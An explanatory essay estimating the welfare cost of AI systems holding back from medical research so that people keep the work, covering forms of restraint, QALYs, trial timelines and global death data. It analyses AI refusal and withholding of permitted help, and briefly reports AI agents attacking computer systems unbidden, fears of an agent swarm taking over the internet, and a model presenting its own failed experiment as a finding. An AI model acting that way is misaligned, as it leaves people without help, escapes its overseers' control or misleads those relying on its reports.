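# The welfare cost of leaving progress to people when AI could cure disease and end poverty sooner

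## What it means for AI to leave work to people

Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do some of the work of curing diseases, proving theorems and making poor countries richer, and it does part of that work faster than people can. Some people argue that it should still leave this work to humans. Those who need the results would then have to wait longer for them. Health economics offers ways to estimate the welfare cost of that delay. Whether the value of human effort can outweigh this cost is partly a question for moral philosophy.

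Suppose an AI system could find a treatment for a common cancer and have it ready for patients in three years, including clinical trials. Researchers working without the AI would need ten years. They are good at the job, care about it, and would like to finish it themselves. Should the AI do the work?

The numbers are invented, but some people who build AI expect real cases of this kind. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He has a personal reason to care about the timing. His father died in 2006 of a rare illness that killed half of its patients, and within four years a breakthrough had made it 95% curable, according to a profile in the technology newsletter Big Technology. So about 45 of every hundred patients died who would have lived had they fallen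 ill a little later. Researchers had not yet found the cure in 2006, but the patients' loss would have been the same if a machine had found it then and withheld it.

A writer in Transformer, a publication about AI, doubts that cures will come as fast as Amodei expects, because discovery also needs instruments, institutions and real-world data, and more intelligence can't make mice breed faster. If so, the gap between three years and ten may be narrower in practice, and restraint would do less harm, though it would still do some unless the gap closed completely.

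A few terms will recur. *Agency* is people's ability to shape outcomes by their own choices and efforts. *Restraint* means that an AI system, or those who control it, deliberately delays or withholds help it could give; an AI that cannot find the treatment is not exercising restraint. The *role-holders* are the people who keep meaningful work because AI leaves it to them, here the cancer researchers. The *payers* are those who stay ill, die or remain poor because help comes later. The *delay* is how much later help arrives under restraint than it would with full AI effort, which is seven years in the example. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened under the alternative choice. We need it to see the payers' loss, because a patient's death in year five looks like any other cancer death until we ask what would have happened had the AI gone ahead.

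### Four forms of restraint

An AI can leave work to people in several ways, some of which keep patients waiting much longer than others. The table applies four of them to the cancer case, on the assumption that a grace period for the researchers would last four years and that a good hint would save them four years.

| Form of restraint | What the AI does | Treatment arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
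| Refusing | Never works on the problem | Year 10 | 7 years |
| Waiting until people have tried | Starts work after four years | Year 7 | 4 years |
| Giving hints or partial help | Names a promising drug target and leaves the rest | Year 6 | 3 years |
| Helping only on request | Starts when someone asks | Year 3 to year 10 | 0 to 7 years |

If an AI refuses to do the work, people lose all the time it would have saved, and this loss grows as AI improves. If it gives researchers a grace period first, the loss depends largely on whether it delays starting the work or only delays publishing the result. For example, if the AI needs three years and the grace period is four, patients lose four years when the AI starts after the grace period, but only one when it starts at once and holds the result until year four. The value of a hint depends on which steps take up the researchers' time, since a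 clue about the drug target doesn't shorten a trial.

Having AI help only on request may be the mildest form of leaving work to people, but only if the right people can ask. If any patient can ask, someone will do so on the first day, and there will be almost no delay. If only cancer researchers can ask, they decide how long patients wait.

Mathematics has already produced a dispute of this sort. In September 2026 an unreleased model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had also resolved more than 100 other long-standing open problems by 21 September. By then the company was working with an independent advisory group of the same name (AGMAI) on how to tell mathematicians about the results. AGMAI's *Responsible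 Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins with a request that AI labs stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. This is a request for refusal, but a qualified one, because part of the group's complaint is that other scientists have no access to these models, and open access would answer that part.

When OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts in October, the Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" (AHM, 2026). As a general rule, this objection would allow AI to help only when mathematicians ask it to. The association's own pledge, however, binds only its members. Proofs and Prompts' *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026) explains that they promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text, and may also promise to keep AI out of their core mathematical work. The pledge delays little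 because AI can still help anyone else.

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the field's highest prize, gives the fullest account of what mathematicians fear losing. The medallists argue that solving a famous problem was always a proxy for understanding. A human proof used to start a long process of talks, simplification and teaching, until students could learn the new idea from a textbook, and they argue that mass-produced answers threaten to disrupt that process. They do not call for AI to stop, and they grant that it could deepen mathematical study. They also see their field as an early example of what other professions will face. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the Association for Human Mathematics shares this view.

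### Restraint for agency and restraint for safety

The medallists' worry would apply even if OpenAI's model were perfectly safe, unlike the better-known safety argument for slowing AI down, which became front-page news the same week. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the improvement of the most advanced models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed the same day, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

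Amodei gave two reasons for the delay. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He wants the delay to buy time for alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Outside evaluators with employee-like access would check that companies use the time for this research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because AI could improve medicine and reduce poverty.

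Some critics suspect a commercial motive. Berkowitz reported that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's case would concentrate power in Anthropic. That may matter for policy, but a commercial motive would not change how long patients wait or what they get in return.

A delay for safety differs from a delay for agency mainly in what patients get in return. A safety delay, if it works, lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would hit cancer patients along with everyone else, while a delay for agency mainly benefits the researchers. A safety delay can also end when the evaluators are satisfied, but the researchers' wish to do the work themselves lasts as long as there is work to do, and a safer and more capable AI only increases the conflict between that wish and the patients' interests. Finally, pacing AI development limits how fast new models improve but leaves people free to use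 today's models on cancer at full effort, which restraint for agency would forbid.

The two reasons, safety and agency, overlap at one point. Amodei also wants time for public deliberation because society should have a say in how people use the technology, and having that say is a form of political agency. An estimate can count this benefit under safety or agency, but not both. The distinction also affects the estimate because the most developed models of delay, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, weigh deaths during the wait against a falling risk of catastrophe. They do not measure what a researcher gains by keeping a job.

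### A proposal to make agency an aim of its own

Arguments for leaving people room to steer their own lives are older than today's AI models. Later discussion draws on one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Free to Optimize*. Most alignment research aims at systems that do what people intend. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) object that a powerful AI can change what people intend, for instance by steering them towards goals that are easier to satisfy. People might then feel in control while their real options shrink. The researchers therefore propose building AI to protect human agency as a separate and primary aim.

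They define agency as the future availability of options and freedoms that lead to well-being. It has two parts: having several valuable goals to choose from, and having the means to achieve the goal one chooses. In their formula the AI picks the action $a$ that makes this sum largest:

$$E_{AI}(H_{eval}(a), I) + K^w(F_t, a)$$

The first term is the AI's estimate of how well the action would satisfy a human evaluator, given the human's intention $I$. The second term covers agency. It is a weighted sum of the values that all goals open to each affected person would have after the action. The weight is 1 if a goal's value has held steady or risen, and a penalty $\zeta$ if it has fallen. Mitelut and colleagues point out that the penalty allows for cases in which no economic gain could make up for a loss of agency.

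They also ran a small simulation in which a person chose repeatedly among four options with equal long-run rewards, while an AI recommended one and nudged up its value with 1/200 of the force of the random drift in the person's values. Over 10,000 steps, a single option crowded out the others. This illustrates how well-meant advice can narrow a life. But the four options start out equally good, so the simulated person gives up little by keeping them all open, far less than a patient gives up by waiting for a treatment.

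The formula does not settle the cancer case. If the AI finds the treatment, the patients' gains have weight 1 and the researchers' lost goal has weight $\zeta$, for which the paper gives no number. If the AI holds back, the patients get sicker and their own goals lose value, so $\zeta$ applies to them as well. Oddly, the formula adds no penalty when a patient dies. Because $\zeta$ multiplies whatever value a goal has left, a goal that falls to zero contributes zero whatever the penalty. Death removes all of a patient's goals, so the formula counts that loss only at face value.

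None of this refutes the proposal, which the three researchers present as a conceptual sketch. When they discuss an AI searching for a cancer cure, they want it to protect the agency of patients and the wider society, and they include the right to life among the rights that AI should respect. They don't say that AI should leave cancer research to people. But they concede that protecting agency would limit the problems AI could take on, and they say they have no solution to that. An estimate of what the forgone solutions would have been worth has to come from another source.

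### Units for the loss

The simplest unit is the *life-year*, one year of life for one person. A treatment that lets a patient live ten years longer yields ten life-years, however healthy or sick the patient is during that time.

A *quality-adjusted life-year*, or QALY, weights each year of life by health, with full health counted as 1 and death as 0. Ten extra years at a weight of 0.8 make 8 QALYs. A *disability-adjusted life-year*, or DALY, is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness. Someone who spends two years ill at a disability weight of 0.3 and then dies twenty years early accounts for 0.6 plus 20, or 20.6 DALYs. QALYs are usually used to measure the benefit of a treatment, and DALYs to measure the health a population loses to a disease.

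*Discounting* gives later benefits less weight than earlier ones. At a discount rate of $r$ per year, the value of a benefit $t$ years away is divided by $(1+r)^t$, so at 3% a hundred life-years gained ten years from now count as about 74. In the cancer case, the researchers' work falls within the next ten years, while many of the years of health that patients lose would have come after that. Discounting therefore shrinks the patients' loss somewhat more than the value of the work. The rate matters much more for benefits generations away.

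The *person-affecting view* counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. It includes today's cancer patients, but not a child conceived only because treatment kept a parent alive. Most of the loss from a seven-year delay falls on people who already exist, so the case against waiting still largely holds under this view. The view weakens the case for a long safety delay far more, because much of the loss from a catastrophe would be the lives of people not yet born.

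### The comparison

These units allow a comparison of the two sides. Suppose the treatment would save 20,000 patients a year and give each of them 10 QALYs. A delay of seven years then loses 1.4 million QALYs. Suppose also that 2,000 researchers keep the work for the full ten years because the AI leaves it to them, which makes 20,000 researcher-years. The *break-even value* of agency in this example is then 70 QALYs per researcher-year, the value at which restraint loses as much as it gains.

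Seventy is a lot, because 1 QALY is the difference between being dead and living a year in perfect health, and losing a research project is not as bad as dying. Restraint passes the test here only if most of its value lies outside the researchers' own lives, perhaps in the students they train or in a society that still understands its own medicine. The Fields medallists make a similar argument about mathematics, where the result might also be different because few patients depend on new theorems. Even there, restraint may reduce welfare, since OpenAI expects that new mathematical discoveries may find a wide range of applications.

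A total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. People with cancer lose the 1.4 million QALYs, while the researcher-years go mostly to people without the disease. Even if the gains from restraint exactly equaled the losses, a patient who died in year five would still have lost the rest of their life, and the gains would go to someone else.

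## Estimating how much sooner AI help would arrive

The opening example assumed a seven-year delay. To estimate a real delay, $D$, we need the date patients would get a treatment with full AI effort and the date they would get it under restraint.

Restraint usually delays a treatment rather than preventing it, because researchers would eventually find many treatments on their own. If AI could deliver a drug in 2035 and people would need until 2050, permanent restraint delays the drug by fifteen years, while an AI that holds back for five years and then starts work delays it by five. The delay also depends on who holds back. If one company keeps its model off a problem and a competitor's model solves it six months later, the treatment arrives six months late, but the same restraint across the whole industry could delay it by decades. After discovery, a drug still has to go through clinical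 trials, approval, manufacture, payment and uptake before it does much good, so a year saved in the laboratory may be lost to delays in these later stages.

### The cost of a late start

Suppose first that nothing disappears: restraint moves the launch of a treatment back by $D$ years and changes nothing else. Let $B$ be the benefit per year once everyone who should get the treatment gets it, and let $u(s)$ be the share of that full uptake reached $s$ years after launch, which climbs from 0 to 1. We count benefits until $H$ years after the earlier launch date. With full AI effort, people gain $B\int_0^H u(s)\,ds$. Under restraint they gain $B\int_0^{H-D} u(s)\,ds$, because the same curve has had $D$ fewer years to run. The loss is the difference:

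$$L = B\int_{H-D}^{H} u(s)\,ds$$

If uptake is complete during those last $D$ years, $u(s)$ equals 1 throughout and the loss is simply

$$L = D \times B$$

The result does not depend on how quickly people take up a treatment, because restraint delays every stage of uptake by $D$ years, whether it takes two years or twenty to reach everyone.

The running example is cancer, which kills roughly 10 million people a year. The International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated 9.7 million deaths for 2022, and the Global Burden of Disease study estimated 10.4 million for 2023. Suppose a new treatment would avert 10% of these deaths at full uptake, or 1 million a year. At that rate, a five-year delay would mean about 5 million deaths that the treatment could have averted. The table compares a treatment that reaches everyone at once with one whose uptake rises steadily over twenty years.

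| Years since the earlier launch date | Deaths left in place, immediate uptake | Deaths left in place, twenty-year uptake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 million | 0.6 million |
| 10 | 5.0 million | 1.9 million |
| 20 | 5.0 million | 4.4 million |
| 25 | 5.0 million | 5.0 million |

Slow uptake spreads the same loss over more years, so discounting reduces it more. At 3% a year, the 5 million deaths count as about 4.6 million with immediate uptake and 3.5 million with slow uptake. But slow uptake also pushes the loss into years when more people have cancer, which makes it larger.

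A treatment like this would prevent about 2,700 deaths a day, a small part of what some people expect from AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that 170,000 people a day would die from all causes in a world without superintelligence, and 2,700 is less than 2% of that. His basic model assumes that death rates drop as soon as a superintelligence launches successfully, with no time for trials or uptake. The formula suggests that leaving out trials can make an estimate of this kind much less accurate, while leaving out slow uptake has little effect.

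### When the loss is smaller

Suppose AI finds the cancer treatment in 2030 and people would have found it in 2035, but the hospitals that run cancer trials have no room for another one until 2034. The AI's drug would then enter trials only one year sooner than the drug people would have found. Patients would get the treatment one year sooner instead of five, so restraint would leave 1 million deaths unprevented instead of 5 million. A shortage of money for trials would have the same effect. If the hospitals made room by delaying another drug, the harm to that drug's patients would reduce the gain.

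The 1 million figure is based on AI helping only with discovery. If AI could also shorten the queue, for instance by finding eligible patients in hospital records, holding it back at every stage would do more harm than holding it back only in the laboratory.

The simple formula also overstates the loss if uptake speeds up over time. In general, the loss depends on the average date at which the treatment reaches people:

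$$L = B \times (D + a_R - a_F)$$

Here $a_F$ is the average wait between launch and uptake with full AI effort, and $a_R$ is the same wait under restraint. If uptake rises steadily over twenty years, the average wait is ten years. Suppose clinics have become quicker by the time of the later launch, so that uptake takes fourteen years and the average wait is seven. The loss is then $5 + 7 - 10 = 2$ years of benefit, or 2 million deaths. This probably understates the loss, because quicker clinics would also speed up uptake of the treatment that launched earlier and was still spreading.

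Another treatment may also arrive first. If researchers find an equally good drug by a different route two years after the AI would have launched its own, and it spreads just as fast, restraint delays the benefit by two years instead of five. Or a far better treatment may replace this one. Slow uptake does matter in that case, because the loss stops growing once the replacement is in use. If the replacement reaches everyone at once, ten years after the earlier launch date, the loss in the table is 5 million deaths with immediate uptake but only 1.9 million with slow uptake.

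### A century of medicine in a decade

The size of $D$ depends on how many of the stages AI can shorten. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei forecast that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, counting from when AI becomes more capable than Nobel laureates in most relevant fields. This is a tenfold speed-up, so the delay is largest for the treatments that are furthest off. A drug that people would develop in ten years would come nine years sooner, and one that would take them fifty years would come forty-five years sooner.

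To get a tenfold speed-up overall, AI must save time at nearly every stage. Drug development can take up to 15 years, according to the trade journalist Bilodeau in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026). Trials take about a decade of that on average, based on figures in Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn't That Far Away* (2026), which leaves perhaps five years for discovery and laboratory tests. If AI sped up only those earlier stages, a typical drug could arrive at most about five years sooner. AI could save much more time on diseases that nobody yet knows how to attack, because people could take decades to find an idea.

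AI has already saved some of those five years. Shroff (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence designed drugs Hit 90% Phase I success rate in trials* that some drug candidates now reach human trials in under 18 months, though these are the fastest cases and the figures come from the industry itself.

However, people still do much of the research, and current models are uneven substitutes for them. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested leading models on its own staff's tasks, such as planning research projects and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models in the October 2026 round met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set a human employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye count that as failure, because somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes. One model ran a pilot experiment that limited the length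 of responses so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A drug researcher who mistook a flaw in an experiment for a biological effect could waste years.

Newer models still fall short of the employee standard. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch tested, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met it, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch's staff analyze data and don't run wet laboratories, so the test is only indirect evidence about medicine. Still, it suggests that restraint today would mostly deprive researchers of a fast but unreliable assistant, which would delay progress less than withholding a replacement would. This could change quickly. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making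 task from the test because one model now usually gets it right on the first try. Models tend to do better on clearly defined tasks like this than on open-ended ones, which fits their recent record in mathematics.

### Trials and approval

Trials are the longest stage, but only part of that time is spent watching patients. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives typical lengths from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people and takes several months. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works and takes up to two years. Phase 3 compares it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients and takes one to four years. Even at their longest, the three phases account for only about seven of the ten years. The rest presumably goes on planning, raising money and waiting between phases.

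Enrolling patients also takes up time within a phase. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a pill for a disease that scars the lungs. The first patient in its Phase 3 trial took a dose in September 2026. Each of the roughly 320 patients gets the drug or a placebo for one year, but the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, about three years after the start. GB-0895, an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines says it optimized with AI, entered Phase 3 in January 2026. Its two trials will enroll 786 people each, which will probably take until the first half of 2028. AI that found and signed up patients faster could save a year or more in these trials without making them less rigorous.

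More effective drugs would also shorten trials. Amodei argued that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, so it takes many patients to see any effect. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. If GB-0895 worked twice as well, its trials would fill in about seven months at the current pace of enrollment, instead of more than two years. But checking for rare side effects takes many patients however well a drug works. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects 1 in 1,000 patients, researchers need to treat about 3,000.

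Picking drugs that fail less often would also help. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs in Phase 1 succeed, as do 33% in Phase 2 and 25% to 30% in Phase 3, so roughly 6 in 100 get through all three. Shroff reports that AI-focused firms have Phase 1 success rates of 80% to 90%, against a historical average of about 50%, but the advantage is much smaller when compared with the FDA's 70%. Even a 90% Phase 1 success rate would raise the overall figure only from about 6 in 100 to 8, and Bilodeau notes that the early advantage may not hold up in later testing.

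AI could save the most time in Phase 2, because most of the remaining drugs fail there. If AI doubled the Phase 2 success rate, about 13 in 100 drugs would get through all three phases. Suppose researchers can test four drugs for a disease at a time and each round takes three years. At today's success rates, they would need an average of 4.4 rounds to find a drug that works. Doubling the Phase 2 rate would reduce that to 2.4 rounds, so the first success would come about six years sooner, even though each trial would take just as long.

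Nobody knows yet whether AI can bring cures sooner. In a 71-patient Phase 2a trial of rentosertib, a drug developed with AI, lung capacity rose by 98 mL over 12 weeks on the top dose and fell by 20 mL on the placebo. Verge Genomics also used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but it did not get past an early-stage trial, Bilodeau reports. These are too few cases to establish a success rate.

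As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI, which relies on IntuitionLabs (2026). IntuitionLabs names rentosertib as the drug closest to full approval, while AIAIAI.FYI names zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda. In zasocitinib's two main trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on a placebo. What counts as an AI drug is disputed. Nimbus, which discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its head of research objects to calling zasocitinib the first AI drug.

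The lack of approvals is weak evidence against fast progress. Zasocitinib dates from 2020, and the FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Even a drug with a large effect that shows within 16 weeks will have taken about seven years to go from compound to decision. If AI had cut discovery time to zero in 2024, most of the resulting drugs would still be in trials today.

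The FDA's review is a small part of this. Zasocitinib's review should take about six months from the acceptance of its application, so even an instant review would bring the drug forward by only half a year. AI drugs also don't yet make up much of what reaches the agency. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites two counts of AI-enabled treatments that have entered trials, 117 and 173. If 6 in 100 succeed, these will yield about 7 to 11 approved drugs over the coming years. FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 new drugs approved between January and 9 October 2026 alone.

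### Getting the treatment to patients

After approval, a drug still has to be made and paid for. Discovery can take up only a small part of the time before a drug reaches patients, as the Covid-19 vaccines show. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020. US regulators authorized the vaccine in December, and many people in poor countries waited well into 2021 or longer for any vaccine. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days. But the later stages can also be shortened a great deal when people treat them as urgent. Trials took months instead of years because governments put up the money early and companies overlapped stages that they normally run one after another.

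Payment for treatment is harder for AI to speed up. The first modern pill to cure hepatitis C went on sale in the United States in late 2013 at $84,000 a course. Prices have since fallen steeply in many countries, but the World Health Organization estimated that 50 million people were still infected in 2022. Many of them don't know it, and health systems have not paid to find and treat them all. AI might make drugs cheaper to produce, but governments and insurers would still have to decide to buy them.

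AI could do more for uptake, because doctors can only treat a disease they have recognized. In October 2026 *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that works through a case by asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

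A diagnostic system can reach patients much sooner than a drug because there is no molecule to find or manufacture, and MAI-DxO already exists. If hospitals left diagnosis to doctors for the doctors' sake, patients would start to lose out as soon as the system was ready for use.

How much they would lose is less clear. The cases were simulations, and the study did not measure whether anyone's health improved. Microsoft also compared its system with individual physicians, but a patient with a baffling illness may see a team of specialists. The real gain for such patients is probably smaller than the gap between 83% and 36% suggests. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but has not given a start date.

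### If AI spreads slowly

Some people who follow drug development closely think that even capable AI will change medicine slowly. In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Dogum (2026) welcomes the new investment but says of the prediction that AI will cure most diseases within ten years, "it's just not going to happen". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, which they expect to take decades because organizations have to change how they work and are most careful where mistakes are dangerous. Similarly, factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

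Medicine fits this description. Lives depend on it, regulators supervise it, and the trials above show how long it takes just to enroll patients. Those who expect slow diffusion may well be right about the pace, and the more of the path that AI cannot shorten, the smaller $D$ becomes. But slow diffusion doesn't necessarily mean that restraint does little harm. If clinics take twenty years to adopt a treatment whenever it arrives, a five-year delay still results in 5 million deaths. Restraint does little harm when slow diffusion cancels most of the head start, as when a drug found five years early spends four of those years waiting for a trial.

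Nobody yet knows how much sooner AI help would arrive, so it is better to average over the possibilities than to pick one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI would bring the cancer treatment forward by five years, a 50% chance of one year and a 20% chance of no gain. The expected delay from restraint is two years, and at one million deaths per year of delay, the expected loss is 2 million deaths. Even for a sceptic who gives the five-year gain only a 10% chance, that possibility alone adds half a million expected deaths.

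## Counting the deaths and illness that a delay leaves in place

Bostrom assumes 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year. At that rate, a five-year delay in medicine would account for 310 million deaths only if the delayed medicine would have prevented every death in those five years.

The multiplication works only if AI would stop nearly everyone from dying. Bostrom's basic model comes close to this by assuming that a superintelligence would develop rejuvenation treatments that hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People could then expect to live about another 1,400 years, so an earlier launch would have prevented almost every death in the year before the launch.

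Less ambitious medicine prevents only some deaths, and the people it saves die later of something else. If a new heart drug would save a woman at 78 and she would then die of cancer at 84, a delay that keeps the drug from her shortens her life by six years. Many other people die of illnesses that doctors already know how to treat, and a discovery may not help them. A better estimate therefore has to start from what people die of.

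### What people die of

The most detailed breakdown comes from the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) puts the total for 2023 at 60.0 million deaths, or about 164,500 a day, slightly below Bostrom's round figure. Many countries keep poor records of why people die, so some of the detail is very uncertain. For example, the estimate for dementia is 2.2 million deaths, with a plausible range of 0.5 million to 5.4 million.

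The table groups the causes. Its last column roughly sorts them by the main obstacle to survival, and a specialist might well classify some of them differently.

| Cause | Deaths in 2023 | Life-years lost per death | What is mainly missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, stroke and other cardiovascular diseases | 19.2 million | 21 | Some of each |
| Cancers | 10.4 million | 25 | New knowledge |
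| Infections, malnutrition, and conditions of mothers and newborns | 10.3 million | 54 | Delivery of existing treatment |
| Injuries | 4.9 million | 45 | Mostly things outside medicine |
| Chronic lung diseases | 4.2 million | 19 | Some of each |
| Diabetes and kidney diseases | 3.5 million | 23 | Some of each |
| Neurological diseases, mainly dementia | 3.0 million | 16 | New knowledge |
| Digestive diseases, including cirrhosis | 2.4 million | 29 | Some of each |
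| Everything else | 2.1 million | 46 | Varies |

Under this classification, about 13.5 million people a year die mainly because nobody knows how to cure them, and 10.3 million mainly because existing treatment doesn't reach them. Another 29.3 million, almost half of the total, die of diseases where better delivery and new knowledge would both help.

Trends since 2000 give some support to the sorting. Age-adjusted death rates have fallen steeply for diseases that doctors have good tools against. The GBD collaborators report declines of 82% for measles, 67% for diarrhoeal diseases and 33% for cardiovascular diseases. The rates for dementia and for pancreatic cancer, which killed about 553,000 people in 2023, have hardly changed. Two decades of extra money and better hospitals did little for these patients, which suggests that they need a discovery.

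The broad categories have exceptions. Cervical cancer killed about 370,000 people in 2023, although vaccination and screening can prevent most cases. Hepatitis C killed nearly 500,000 through cirrhosis and liver cancer, a decade after a cure went on sale. Some newborns die of conditions that even the best hospitals can't treat.

Children's deaths are the clearest case of existing treatment not reaching the people who need it. According to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), 4.9 million children died before age five in 2024, including 2.3 million newborns. Among newborns, premature birth caused 36% of deaths and complications during birth caused 21%. Among older infants and young children, malaria caused 17%, pneumonia 16% and diarrhoea 12%. Proven, low-cost measures and decent health care could prevent most of these deaths, according to the World Health Organization's release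 *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026).

UNICEF projects that, on current trends, another 27.3 million children will die before their fifth birthday by 2030. If every country had the average child mortality of today's high-income countries, 17.4 million of them, nearly two-thirds, would live. Preventing those deaths would require no new discoveries, but it would take higher incomes, roads and trained midwives as well as medicine.

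These figures support a common objection to large claims about AI and health, which is that better drugs won't help people who still die for want of drugs that cost a few dollars. That may be true for many of the 10.3 million. But some inventions are much easier to deliver than others. A vaccine that protected a child against malaria for life after one dose would need far fewer clinic visits than today's methods. The objection is also weak for cancer and dementia, for which even the richest patients cannot buy a cure.

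### From deaths to life-years

A death count gives the same weight to the death of a newborn and the death of a 90-year-old. To account for age, the GBD collaborators count each death as the number of years a person of that age could still expect to live. They base this life expectancy on the lowest death rate that any country has achieved at each age. By this method, people who died in 2023 lost 1.81 billion years of life, or about 30 years per death.

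The number of life-years lost per death varies widely around this average. A death from malaria, which mostly kills young children, loses 73 life-years, while a death from dementia loses 12. Diseases that mainly need new knowledge cause more deaths than those that mainly need delivery (13.5 million versus 10.3 million), but fewer lost life-years (312 million versus 553 million). Someone who cares about life-years should therefore worry a good deal about whether AI's help would include delivery.

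Disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) count illness among people who survive as well as years of life lost to early death. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the world total for 2023 at 2.80 billion DALYs. If 1.81 billion of those come from early death, illness accounts for roughly 1 billion.

Counting illness as well as deaths matters more for some diseases than for others. Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, accounted for 193 million DALYs, about 95% of them from deaths. Diabetes accounted for 90 million, but only about half came from deaths, and the rest came from living with the disease and its complications, such as failing eyesight. Mental disorders barely appear in the death figures, partly because GBD counts suicide as an injury. An estimate based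 only on recorded causes of death would therefore include almost none of the benefit of an AI finding a cure for depression.

These figures can overstate the years of life lost to a delay. The average of thirty life-years lost per death assumes that each person would otherwise have had the best survival rates found anywhere, but a treatment may restore only some of those years. A patient whom a cancer drug saves at 70 often has a weak heart too, and a child who survives malaria in a poor country still faces the other dangers there. Past delays provide the best evidence of how many years treatments actually restore.

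### When the treatment already exists

South Africa is one of the best-documented cases. By 2000, combinations of antiretroviral drugs could keep people with HIV alive, and their price was falling fast. President Thabo Mbeki questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. His government restricted nevirapine, a drug that reduces transmission from mother to child, even though its maker had offered to supply it free for five years. It also obstructed grants from the Global Fund, an international body that pays for treatment.

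Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, compared what South Africa did from 2000 to 2005 with what it could reasonably have done. They assumed that a willing government would have treated 5% of those in need in 2000 and 50% by 2005. For each year, they multiplied the gap between this and actual coverage by the number of AIDS deaths. In 2005, for example, 320,000 people died of AIDS and 23% of those in need had treatment instead of 50%, so they counted 27% of the deaths, or 86,400 lives, as lost.

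Over the six years, the loss was about 334,300 lives. Chigwedere and colleagues assumed that treatment would have given each patient 6.7 more years, so these deaths account for 2.2 million lost life-years. They also estimated that 35,000 babies caught HIV because their mothers did not get nevirapine. At 45 years per baby, that adds 1.6 million life-years, for a total of 3.8 million.

The estimate's main weakness is its assumption about how much treatment coverage South Africa could have achieved. The loss falls to 226,800 lives if the country could have reached only 40% coverage by 2005, and rises to 503,300 if it could have reached 70%, about the level in neighbouring Namibia. The number of deaths is uncertain too. Chigwedere and colleagues used 290,000 AIDS deaths for 2003, whereas *HAART* (2005), an article about the cost of HIV treatment, put them at 370,000. On the other hand, Chigwedere's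 team left out the onward infections that treatment would have prevented, and assumed coverage well below the 85% that Botswana achieved.

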